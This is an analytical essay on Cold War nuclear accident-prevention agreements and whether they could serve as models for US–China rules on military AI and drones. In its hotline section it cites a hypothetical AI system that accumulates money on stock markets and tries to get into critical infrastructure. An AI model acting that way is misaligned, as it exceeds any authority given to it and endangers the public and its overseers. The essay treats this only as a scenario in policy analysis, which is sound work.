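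The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it. Most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories held five major workshops in two years, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. But they lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers, because other people handled most of the approved subjects.

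There were grounds for the caution, because safety was a real aim of the Chinese program but was mixed up with the development of better weapons. In 1994 the Chinese told their visitors that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. During the week of the visit to Mianyang, China conducted a test at Lop Nur, which Hecker learned about only later. He cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that this test demonstrated the principles for a more advanced generation of warheads and helped China towards missiles that carry several warheads each. A later test, in July 1996, did demonstrate a safety improvement, less sensitive explosives.

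Hecker also thinks the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in what they produced. They wanted to see how the laboratories recruited people, organized research and kept up confidence in their weapons, and they later rebuilt their own weapons academy along similar lines. He tells this as a story about Chinese skill, to counter the common belief that China simply stole its designs. A critic of cooperation could take the same story as a warning that if people pass on their most valuable knowledge by working together, they also pass on knowledge that nobody meant to share.

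The program ended in 1999. A House committee under Christopher Cox had been investigating satellite and missile technology exports and widened its inquiry to include espionage at the weapons laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Congress and the agencies then discouraged contacts, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

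A government panel headed by Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious in its April 1999 findings. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought the Chinese were more likely to have used the information to inform their own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against ending scientific contacts, which it thought could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Hecker says that Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

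Attempts to restart the exchange failed because the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe their past cooperation. In late 2003, Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research. Qian wanted a letter stating that the cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because of the Cox report. Qian would not give way because the report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose families had begun to suspect them of copying their life's work.

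### Politics and the engineers

Four episodes are too few to show which cause mattered most. Ding chose them himself, and all four involve American decisions. The Russian and Chinese cases differ in how often engineers met, but also in the balance of knowledge between the two sides, the fear of spies and the state of relations in Washington. Even three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most half of these. A political explanation can also fit the same table fairly easily.

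The political uproar of 1999 explains why the contacts with China stopped, but it doesn't fully explain why the United States withheld the kind of weapons safety assistance that interests Ding. American officials had already declined to share it twice. They refused the PAL request in the early 1980s, when relations with Beijing were improving and the Cox report was well over a decade away, and they kept weapons safety out of the laboratory program in 1994.

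A more serious difficulty is that politics may have limited the engineers' contact with each other. In 1994, weapons scientists on both sides were willing to meet and discuss warhead safety, but American officials would not let them develop the regular exchanges that Ding considers necessary. If distrust of China caused both the limited contact and the refusal to share, then the limited contact was not an independent cause of the refusal. Ding could still be right about what a transfer requires, but the explanation would be less useful for understanding why some rivals receive one.

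China's dealings with Russia are a rough test outside his four cases. Hecker found in Russian sources that the two countries' weapons institutes have worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to nuclear weapons, but he found little about safety, security or the control of nuclear materials. Long contact between weapons engineers is evidently not enough to produce cooperation on safety if their governments are interested in something else. The evidence is incomplete, though, because much of this work is secret, and the Los Alamos scientists thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

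If they were right, the American refusal of the 1980s may have done little except send China to another supplier. The United States would also have lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons. Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the refusal had these effects, and that uncertainty is itself a drawback of having ended the talks.

RAND concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Chinese experience supports a weaker version of this claim. Two decades of visits did not protect the weapons laboratories' exchange from one congressional report, but the civilian work recovered in the 2000s and led to a joint training center for nuclear security, which opened outside Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes some of what the civilian institutes learned there and earlier also reached China's weapons sites. According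 to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, but Chinese and American experts met again at the center in July 2026.

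## Why the rivals cooperated

Washington and Moscow exchanged warnings, reassurances and even advice while keeping nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The four main explanations are that each side's safety depended partly on the other's; that the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders; that agreement was politically useful, especially after China and the Soviet Union fell out; and that officers and scientists on the two sides shared professional problems. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about when the rivals would cooperate.

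### Mutual vulnerability

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. Two states can therefore arm against each other even if neither wants to attack.

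According to Jervis, rivals are more likely to cooperate when cooperation pays well, a breakdown is costly, cheating gains little and being cheated does limited harm. A short calculation shows how these fit together. Let *G* be how much better off a government is if both sides keep a bargain than if it alone cheats. Let *L* be how much worse off it is if it alone keeps the bargain than if neither side does. If it thinks the other side will keep the bargain with probability *q*, it does better by keeping it too when

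*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1, *L* might be 9 for an agreement to scrap missiles, so a government has to be more than 90% sure that its rival will keep the bargain. For a promise to keep a teletype line working, *L* might be a quarter, so the government has to be only more than 20% sure. If a government gains more by cheating than by keeping the bargain, *G* is negative and no amount of trust is enough in a single dealing. Repeated dealings can change that, because a cheat loses the benefits of later cooperation. Jervis also recommends splitting a large bargain into several small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once.

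Secure second-strike forces help because they make war ruinous, which raises the value of avoiding it, and because they let a state survive being deceived, which lowers *L*. They are also fairly cheap. Jervis put the American cost of deterring a direct attack at less than 1% of national output. Both sides can have these forces at once, and, as McNamara saw, each has some reason to want the other to have them.

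However, a shared fear of war can encourage bullying, since each side may try to convince the other that it will not back down. Kosygin's threat of military action in 1967 relied on this fear. Mutual vulnerability therefore gives rivals a common interest but does not guarantee that they will act on it.

Jervis later questioned how well the security dilemma fits the Cold War, since in a security dilemma both sides would be content with roughly what they have. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) cites research suggesting that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin. That aim was offensive, but his reasons for caring about Berlin may have been defensive, such as propping up East Germany and keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Jervis also considers a "deep" security dilemma, in which each side would settle for safety but their social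 systems are too opposed for either to feel safe. If the Cold War was of this kind, there were no missed chances for radically better relations.

The accident agreements do not depend on settling this dispute. Even a Soviet leader who wanted the Americans out of Berlin did not want a bomber crash in Greenland to start a nuclear war.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The danger of accidental war was much the same in 1960 as in 1963. According to the crisis explanation, the rivals cooperated because Kennedy and Khrushchev had spent the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis worrying about that danger. A direct line between the two governments had been a respectable idea since 1958, but they agreed to set one up only after the crisis, within eight months.

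When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles during the crisis, he tried to reassure Kennedy by writing that the Soviets were "of sound mind" and knew they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any reason for an American first strike. Khrushchev had an excellent reason to want a faster line, because he needed to reassure an enemy and his message took hours to arrive.

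The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis seems to have persuaded both governments to stop waiting for a wider disarmament treaty. The crisis cannot explain the locks on nuclear weapons, because Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe four months earlier, and Americans had begun discussing them with Soviet counterparts in 1961.

Recent scares help explain the date of the hotline but do little to explain the dates of the other agreements. The 1971 agreement came nine years after the missile crisis, with no comparable scare shortly before it. At sea, the *Walker* collisions of May 1967 probably encouraged the American proposal ten months later, but Moscow took more than two and a half years to accept. The false alarm of November 1979 was also frightening, but no new agreement followed soon after.

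### Détente and China

By 1969, both governments had reasons to sign agreements with each other that had little to do with accidents. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the White House regarded the strategic arms talks (SALT) as a tactical part of a larger plan. It wanted the talks and other agreements to give Soviet leaders "a compelling stake" in peaceful relations, so that they would avoid adventures elsewhere. An accident agreement suited this purpose well because it demanded little of either side and almost nobody could object to preventing accidental war.

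China gave both sides a further motive. *The New Balance in Asia* reports that Nixon, in a television interview in July 1970, treated the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing as making Moscow easier to manage. He was in no hurry for détente with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first. His announcement in July 1971 that he would visit China gave the Soviets good reason to show that Washington was still dealing with them. It may have hastened the signing in September, but it probably had little effect on the text, because the Federation of American Scientists account says the main issues were settled that summer.

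Much of the evidence for Soviet anxiety about China comes from Kissinger, who had a stake in the story. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he acknowledges that his records of conversations with Dobrynin between 1969 and 1971 mention China more often than Dobrynin's do. He suggests that the two men were reporting to different superiors in different ways, and he recalls Dean Acheson's warning that nobody comes off second best in his own memorandum. The Soviet proposal for joint measures against a provocative attack by a third party is better evidence because it came from the Soviet delegation.

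Political interest also kept the arms talks going when there were good excuses to stop them, such as the entry of American troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970. On 4 May, Kissinger told Nixon by telephone that Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser close to Brezhnev, had said the Soviet Union might have to break off the talks if the bombing continued. Two days later, Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet reaction at the talks was the minimum one could expect, and guessed that Soviet leaders had been tempted at least to suspend them. The delegations carried on, and the working groups on accidents and the hotline finished their drafts in 1971.

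Détente helps explain why the agreements of 1971 and 1972 were formal documents that leaders were eager to sign. It cannot explain the earliest case, because Americans were already talking to Soviet scientists about locks for nuclear weapons in 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up. It also does not explain why the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente.

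### Officers and scientists

In *Unarmed Forces*, Cornell University political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and campaigners working across the East–West divide, such as the Pugwash conferences, sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet policy. He says they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. He used Russian archives as well as interviews, so his evidence goes beyond what the scientists believed they had achieved.

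Outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but a leader they persuaded could change policy without winning over a parliament. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) finds that activists became freer after 1989 but less effective at getting their policies adopted. This may partly explain why a private conversation with a well-placed Soviet physicist in 1962 could be worth having.

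Shared work also helps by giving people on both sides the same practical problem. A Soviet captain and an American captain both need to know whether the ship ahead is about to turn. They can see the value of a signal without approving of each other's governments, and each can tell when the other's objection is silly. The naval talks of 1971 and 1972 took only eighteen days of meetings.

Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, finds its case powerful and stresses that officials listened to these scientists because they were credible. He singles out the test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Scientists on both sides had come to think that missile defenses might speed up the arms race, and the book traces how this view reached Soviet policy.

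Evangelista mainly studied nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces, not accident-prevention agreements, and the clearest successes reported in the 1995 article are from the 1980s. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on newer research about Pugwash, he says that later historians can give a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could. The talks about locks match his theory most closely, but their effect on Soviet decisions remains unproven.

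Bringing experts together was not enough either. In November 1958, delegations from ten countries met in Geneva to study how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western experts wanted to discuss inspection and warning technology, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss withdrawing troops and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The delegations went home in December without an agreement. Experts can work out a good rule quickly, but only if their governments let them look for one.

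### Testing the explanations against the balance of forces

The early and later cases happened under very different military conditions. The warhead figures below are rounded and include short-range weapons. The Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads, 1962 | About 25,500 | About 3,300 |
| Nuclear warheads, 1972 | About 26,500 | About 14,500 |
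| Long-range missile launchers, October 1962 | About 300 | About 40 on land; submarines carried roughly 100 missiles of much shorter range |
| Long-range missile launchers, 1972 | 1,710 | About 2,350, including some under construction |

In 1962 the United States had nearly eight warheads for every Soviet one. By 1972 it had fewer than two, and the Soviet Union had more missile launchers. The Americans were still well ahead in bombers, which the launcher figures leave out. They were also fitting several warheads to each missile, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes.

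Americans disagreed about whether this was parity, meaning rough equality between the two forces. According to an archival critique of the SALT agreements in National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the balance was quickly eroding in Moscow's favor and the agreements seemed to encourage further Soviet improvements. The Soviet Union was at least much closer in strength to the United States than it had been.

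The hotline and the American talks about locks evidently did not require parity, because the rivals were nowhere near it. The Soviet Union had much more to lose in a war, but by 1962 the United States was vulnerable enough to care about a Soviet accident. Suppose the Soviet Union had 40 missiles that could reach American cities and a surprise attack had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 40 would be about 13% (0.95^40). No sensible president would take those odds, and hundreds of other Soviet missiles could reach his allies in Western Europe.

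Later Soviet agreements with other countries give this some support. Moscow signed accident agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977, although both had much smaller arsenals than the Soviet Union. In 1988 it signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own. The comparison is imperfect because all three countries were American allies, so a clash with any of them could have involved the United States.

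Fear of accidents gives a government reason to cooperate only if it believes the other side's accidents could do it serious harm. The harm doesn't have to amount to assured destruction, and for two navies it could be a collision that killed fifty sailors.

Parity probably affected the kind of agreement the rivals could reach. It made the strategic arms talks possible, since neither side would have easily agreed to freeze forces at a ratio of eight to one, and the 1971 agreement came out of those talks. It also gave the Soviet navy the standing to insist on equal treatment. But parity and détente arrived at about the same time, so the timing does not distinguish their effects.

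### Did either side accept being vulnerable?

Some political scientists doubt that the rivals ever accepted mutual vulnerability. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), argues that American leaders in the 1970s did not trust the nuclear stalemate to last. They kept looking for technical advantages and saw arms control partly as a way to steer the competition toward areas where the United States was strong. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue more generally that a stalemate can be reversed, because a state's missiles are safe only until its rival gets better at finding and hitting them, and that both sides therefore keep competing.

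The record of SALT gives them considerable support. *The New Balance in Asia* reports that Nixon was determined not to begin the talks under conditions that would limit American freedom to develop missile defenses and multiple warheads. A government that had fully accepted vulnerability would have had little reason to protect both programs. The two countries agreed in May 1972 to restrict missile defenses severely, but the restrictions did not stop work on more accurate missiles or multiple warheads.

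In July 1970, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin about new launch sites for two kinds of Soviet missile. According to the U.S. Department of State record, he said that a limit on missile defenses would leave American Minuteman missiles exposed to a Soviet first strike. Dobrynin replied that Kissinger knew the Soviets had no intention of launching one. Kissinger denied knowing this and said that what mattered was what reasonable people could deduce from the weapons. In the same conversation, he said the United States was ready in principle to make arrangements on accidental war.

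A government can build missiles accurate enough to destroy its rival's missiles and also install a hotline without contradicting itself. Even if it hopes to destroy those missiles in a war it has chosen to fight, it doesn't want a war to start by accident, probably at a bad moment and with its own forces unprepared. To see the value of a hotline, it only has to accept that an unplanned war would be terrible.

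The agreements also did not cover the areas where this competition was most intense, such as the trailing of missile submarines and launch on warning. It is unclear whether the negotiators always avoided these subjects deliberately, but covering them would have made agreement much harder to reach.

Rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents without accepting that they are vulnerable to each other, but competing to escape that vulnerability makes the cooperation less effective. Missiles that are vulnerable to attack add to the pressure to launch during a false alarm, so each improvement in one side's ability to destroy the other's forces increased the danger that the accident agreements were meant to reduce. Jervis thought a government could offset its rival's improvements by spending much less on protecting its own weapons. Green, Lieber and Press think this was harder and less certain than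 he supposed, and we cannot tell from the accident agreements alone who is right.

### The rejection of Open Skies

A failed proposal helps test explanations drawn from successful ones. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, was meant to make it hard to prepare a surprise attack unseen. Premier Nikolai Bulganin seemed interested, but Khrushchev told Eisenhower almost at once that he considered it a plan for spying.

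He had a point. The duties were equal on paper, but American planes would have learned more than Soviet ones, because the United States already revealed a great deal in its maps, newspapers and budget hearings, while the Soviet Union left whole cities off its maps. American flights might also have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than Americans feared, a weakness it had good reason to hide from a stronger rival. Schelling had seen that foreign observers could help their own government choose targets, and aerial photographs could do the same on a much larger scale.

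The danger of nuclear war was present in 1955, and Open Skies would not have removed any weapons. But it would have exposed a large amount of valuable secret information, which the agreements discussed earlier avoided. This is probably the best explanation for the Soviet rejection, although the proposal had other weaknesses. Eisenhower announced it at a summit without detailed preparation between the two sides, and some of his advisers expected Moscow to refuse and saw propaganda value in that.

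Later events also suggest that secrecy was the main obstacle. American U-2 planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission in 1956, and satellites took over in the 1960s. The Soviets soon had photographic satellites too. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by 1972 the two governments relied on satellites to check the limits on their missiles and promised not to interfere with each other's verification. The Soviets accepted in practice some of what they had refused in 1955 once they could no longer prevent it and could do the same to the United States.

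### Conditions present in each case

Some entries in the table below are judgements, including "low cost to forces", which means that a government could comply without giving up weapons or changing its war plans much.

| Case | Shared danger | Recent shock | Low cost to forces | Little secret information exposed | Equal duties | Professional counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock disclosures, 1961–63 | Yes | Only for the later ones | Yes | Yes | No duties on either side | Yes, scientists |
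| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, communications staff |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, technical advisers in the SALT talks |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Yes | Repeated collisions, but no single crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, naval officers |
| Open Skies, 1955 (rejected) | Yes | No | Yes | No | On paper, with unequal effects | No |

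In all four successful cases, the rivals shared a danger and could cooperate with little burden on their forces and little exposure of secrets. All four involved professional counterparts only if a few communications engineers and technical advisers count. The three formal arrangements gave both sides equal duties. In the fourth case, the Americans told the Soviets about the locks on nuclear weapons and asked for nothing in return. Only the hotline clearly followed a single recent shock.

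Four successes cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. If 80% of the proposals the rivals discussed would have placed little burden on their forces, and this had no effect on which ones succeeded, there would still be a 41% chance that all four successes were low-burden proposals. Open Skies would also have placed little burden on their forces, and it failed.

Some other agreements lacked one of the three common conditions. The SALT limits on missiles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed a day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, imposed real restrictions on forces. The American and Russian exchanges on warhead safety in the 1990s revealed more sensitive information than any of the four cases, though the two governments were by then on much better terms. The rivals could accept restrictions on their forces when satellites let them check compliance, and perhaps could share more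 sensitive information once they were no longer enemies. This small record includes no case in which they cooperated to prevent an accident that neither thought could hurt it.

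## The case for copying the agreements for AI

Supporters of copying the Cold War agreements for AI argue that the United States and China each need only want to avoid a war that starts because a drone malfunctioned or a program did something nobody ordered, and think that a message or a rule of conduct would help. They do not have to trust each other or agree about how to govern a country. Supporters therefore see no sense in waiting for relations to improve, because countries on good terms have the least need of a hotline.

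### A shared danger without trust

Military technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out the argument in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They point out that American and Soviet leaders accepted that war might come but wanted to avoid starting one by mistake. Horowitz and Scharre think militaries that use AI have the same interest.

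One danger they describe is haste. A military that expects its rival to field a new system first may cut its own testing short, and the rival may then do the same, leaving both with less reliable weapons than either wanted. Another danger arises when the weapons meet. A human captain ordered to defend his country's claims can use judgment to avoid starting a war, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when that no longer suits the situation. If it fires, the other government can't tell whether anyone meant it to, and the vessel's operators may have lost the radio link they need to call it back.

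The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it urged the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commission admitted that nobody could verify these promises but thought they could still help, because a country confident that its rival has kept humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch system.

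An automated launch system also endangers its owner, so *G* in the earlier formula is positive. The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in that game each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, which would make *G* negative. The incentives the commission describes are more favorable to cooperation. If *G* is 3 and *L* is 1, a government does better by keeping humans in charge whenever it is more than 25% sure that its rival will too.

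That doesn't hold for every government. The commission conceded that some leaders might trust machines more than officers to carry out a launch order. Horowitz and Scharre add that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation.

The same commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes its prediction that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". The two positions are compatible because a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would only repeat existing American policy, whereas a ban would make the United States give up useful weapons for nothing if Russia or China broke it.

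The precedent has drawn some interest in China. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, recommended confidence-building measures between China and the United States, including on military AI, and cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. One colonel's article is weak evidence of what his government wants, but it suggests that Chinese officers can discuss the precedent without treating it as an American trick.

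### A hotline for AI incidents

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor advisory organization Founders Pledge, bases his proposal on the agreements of 1963 and 1971. He wants the U.S. and Chinese governments either to open a dedicated link for AI incidents or to agree explicitly to discuss them on their existing links. He also wants an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" that would oblige them to use the link.

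He gives two examples of how the link might help. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced AI system that is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing might want to call Washington at once. The second example resembles the 1971 duty to report a third country's unexplained nuclear explosion, except that the two governments might also have to act together within minutes.

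Washington and Beijing set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and added a military telephone link in 2008. Ruhl reports that the American military apparently used the telephone link in 2020, when it learned that Chinese officers were seriously worried about an attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, allegedly assured his counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. The details of that conversation are disputable, and Ruhl notes that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines.

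A harder problem is that Chinese officials often don't answer hotline calls. They ignored American calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Ruhl takes this as a reason to work harder on building a shared habit of using hotlines, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, offers a less encouraging explanation in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). He thinks Chinese officials treat military links as a reward for good behavior, and that they deliberately make encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, they are ignoring calls on purpose, and adding another hotline will not change that.

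That policy might not extend to civilian AI. A Chinese official may want American patrol crews to worry about what happens if they come too close, but gains nothing from leaving Americans unsure about a malfunctioning trading program. This is a reason to keep AI incidents separate from arguments about ships and aircraft, though the drone in Ruhl's first example falls under both.

Ruhl also proposed that each government announce major AI training runs and deployments of new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches. He pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order already required American companies to report large training runs to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government would need another legal basis for collecting this information before sharing it.

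The hotline proposal has come closest to adoption, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish an AI incident channel. As in 1963, setting up the channel is easier than agreeing on when the two countries must use it.

### Rules of the road for machines

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre outline an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how military drones and autonomous ships behave near another country's forces, especially in the air and at sea. Governments could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and set up a military channel for questions and complaints. The paper presents the agreement as a preliminary idea for study and does not specifically advocate it.

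The case for copying the agreements also draws on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Governments needed these rules because captains could be out of contact with their capitals for months and had to act on their own. An autonomous ship out of radio contact is in a similar position, but it can't be expected to use common sense.

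Rules about conduct are easier to verify than rules about software. No military will let its rival read the code that steers its drones, and a government could change the code after an inspection anyway. But anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance or cuts across a ship's bow. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a later report by Shugart, sorts possible rules this way.

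| The other side can usually check | The other side usually cannot check |
|---|---|
| Where a drone it can see is, and how it moves | Whether a person or software is steering it |
| Its lights, markings and radio broadcasts | When its programming tells it to open fire |
| Visible weapons, in some cases | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| How it behaves in routine encounters | How many similar drones are in the area |

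Horowitz and Scharre suggest that drones could carry lights or radio signals showing how autonomous they are. Judged by Shugart's list, these signals would be hard to rely on because the other side could see them but not check whether they were true. Even an accurate signal might mislead, because operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and a foreign crew would know much less about them.

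A good rule would be one that a government does not want to break. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second" posture, in which a country announces that its autonomous ships and aircraft will return fire but never fire first. If every country adopted this posture and every machine worked as intended, no machine would start a battle.

The weakness of a shoot-second rule is that it depends on every machine working. Suppose that in one of every thousand encounters, one country's drones wrongly conclude that they are under fire. Over 500 independent encounters in a year, the chance of at least one unprovoked shot is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The other side's drones would then shoot back, as announced. The rule therefore needs reliable sensors, and preferably a person who can stop the exchange.

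Governments may also decide that the rules put their forces at too great a disadvantage in wartime. Prize law required submarines in the First World War to surface, where their targets could attack them. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare instead. Drones that must wait for the other side to shoot could be at a similar disadvantage if the first salvo decides the battle.

According to Ruhl, the NSCAI also suggested an incidents agreement modeled on the one from 1972. In 2023, the fund he manages gave CNAS $100,000 to develop the idea, and the German fund Zukunft Bewahren added $100,000 for a workshop. Ruhl discloses his fund's support in the article that recommends the work. The resulting report contains draft wording, but there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have negotiated such an agreement.

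Russia may have been another possible partner. In August 2017, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov named the 1972 agreement as one that the United States and Russia could update. An update could have covered drones.

### A collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and eventually hit it, and the drone crashed into the sea. Shugart writes that the fighter's maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

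The definitions in the 1972 agreement make its protection depend on having people aboard, although its drafters were not trying to leave out drones. They define an aircraft as a "manned" craft and a warship as a ship with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline.

Later agreements have the same gap. A 2014 memorandum between the American and Chinese defense ministries, which sets rules for encounters at sea, defines a military vessel by referring to two other texts, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a multinational code for naval encounters. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, Founders Pledge's account of the 2023 workshop, traces these references to a definition that seems to exclude ships without crews.

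Changing the definition would not be enough, because many of the rules protect people. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel. A drone has no bridge crew to dazzle, but jamming its control link or blinding its cameras could have the same effect, and the memorandum covers neither. Ships are also expected to talk to each other on frequencies that a drone may not be able to use. Some general rules of navigation, such as the duty to keep a lookout at all times, have similar problems.

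The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been working on rules for autonomous ships. In early 2024 it planned to issue voluntary guidance in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. Such rules would also help naval drones, since the 1972 agreement and its successors rely heavily on the ordinary rules of the road.

Even perfect definitions might not have prevented the Reaper collision. Shugart writes in a report for CNAS that confidence-building measures likely would not have prevented it, because nothing stops a state from breaking an agreement if it wants to. The pilot may not have meant to hit the drone, but the harassment before the collision was hardly accidental.

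This objection is strong, but a rule can do more than prevent an incident on the day. The 1972 agreement worked largely through complaints, which sometimes ended a pattern of harassment after several incidents. Russian pilots had also harassed American drones over Syria, and if the agreement had covered drones, American officers could have raised that pattern as a violation in the private navy channel. Moscow could still have ignored the complaint. There was less reason to expect it to care in 2023 than in 1983, because Russia was at war in Ukraine and the United States was arming the other side.

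### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested its ideas at the workshop in Washington, which took place shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The participants included current and former American policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts, some from leading companies. Founders Pledge lists no Chinese officials among them, although some participants had recently attended unofficial talks with Chinese experts.

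Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, ran the exercise. In the scenario, it is 2030 and China is holding live-fire drills in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of drones in the air and at sea, and war seems close. The organizers divided the participants into groups and gave each a different assumption about which safety measures the two countries had adopted before the crisis.

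Shugart prepared three options. In the simplest, Washington would announce that its own drones would follow the existing rules for crewed ships and aircraft. The second was to make small changes to the agreements with China so that they clearly covered drones. The third was a longer negotiation over new rules, including a ban on carrying nuclear weapons on drones and a way to announce that a drone had "gone rogue". An expert interviewed for the report said the nuclear ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of never discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft has nuclear weapons aboard.

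Shugart concluded that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. One or both sides might abandon them because shooting down a drone shows determination without killing anyone. A leader can order or tolerate this more easily than an attack on a crewed ship, and Shugart calls it a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A rule that protects drones would remove that option, and a leader who still wanted to show force might attack a crewed target instead.

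His draft rules allow for this. Either side could exempt its drones at any time and for as long as it liked, except from the nuclear ban. That makes the rules easier to sign, but it also means they could lapse when a misreading would be most dangerous. They would be most useful earlier, in routine encounters, where they might prevent an incident from becoming a crisis.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, a trade-press report on the exercise, instead emphasizes the participants' view that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart told the reporter that Washington would give up little, since it would probably program its drones to follow them anyway. If so, publicly adopting the rules would not make American drones much safer, but Chinese crews would know what to expect from them.

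The exercise is better at finding a proposal's weak points than at showing how often the proposal would fail. It used one scenario, and its mostly American experts had to guess what Chinese leaders would do. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on safety rules for drones that day than in all the years before. The participant meant this as praise, but it also shows how little these ideas had been tested.

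### A permissive action link for AI

The third proposal comes from Jason Matheny, a member of the NSCAI and the founding director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET's *AI, War Games and the Challenge of China*, adapted from a podcast interview, says he was looking for a "permissive action link for AI". Like the nuclear locks, a device that made China's autonomous weapons obey only authorized Chinese commanders would protect Americans too, without a treaty.

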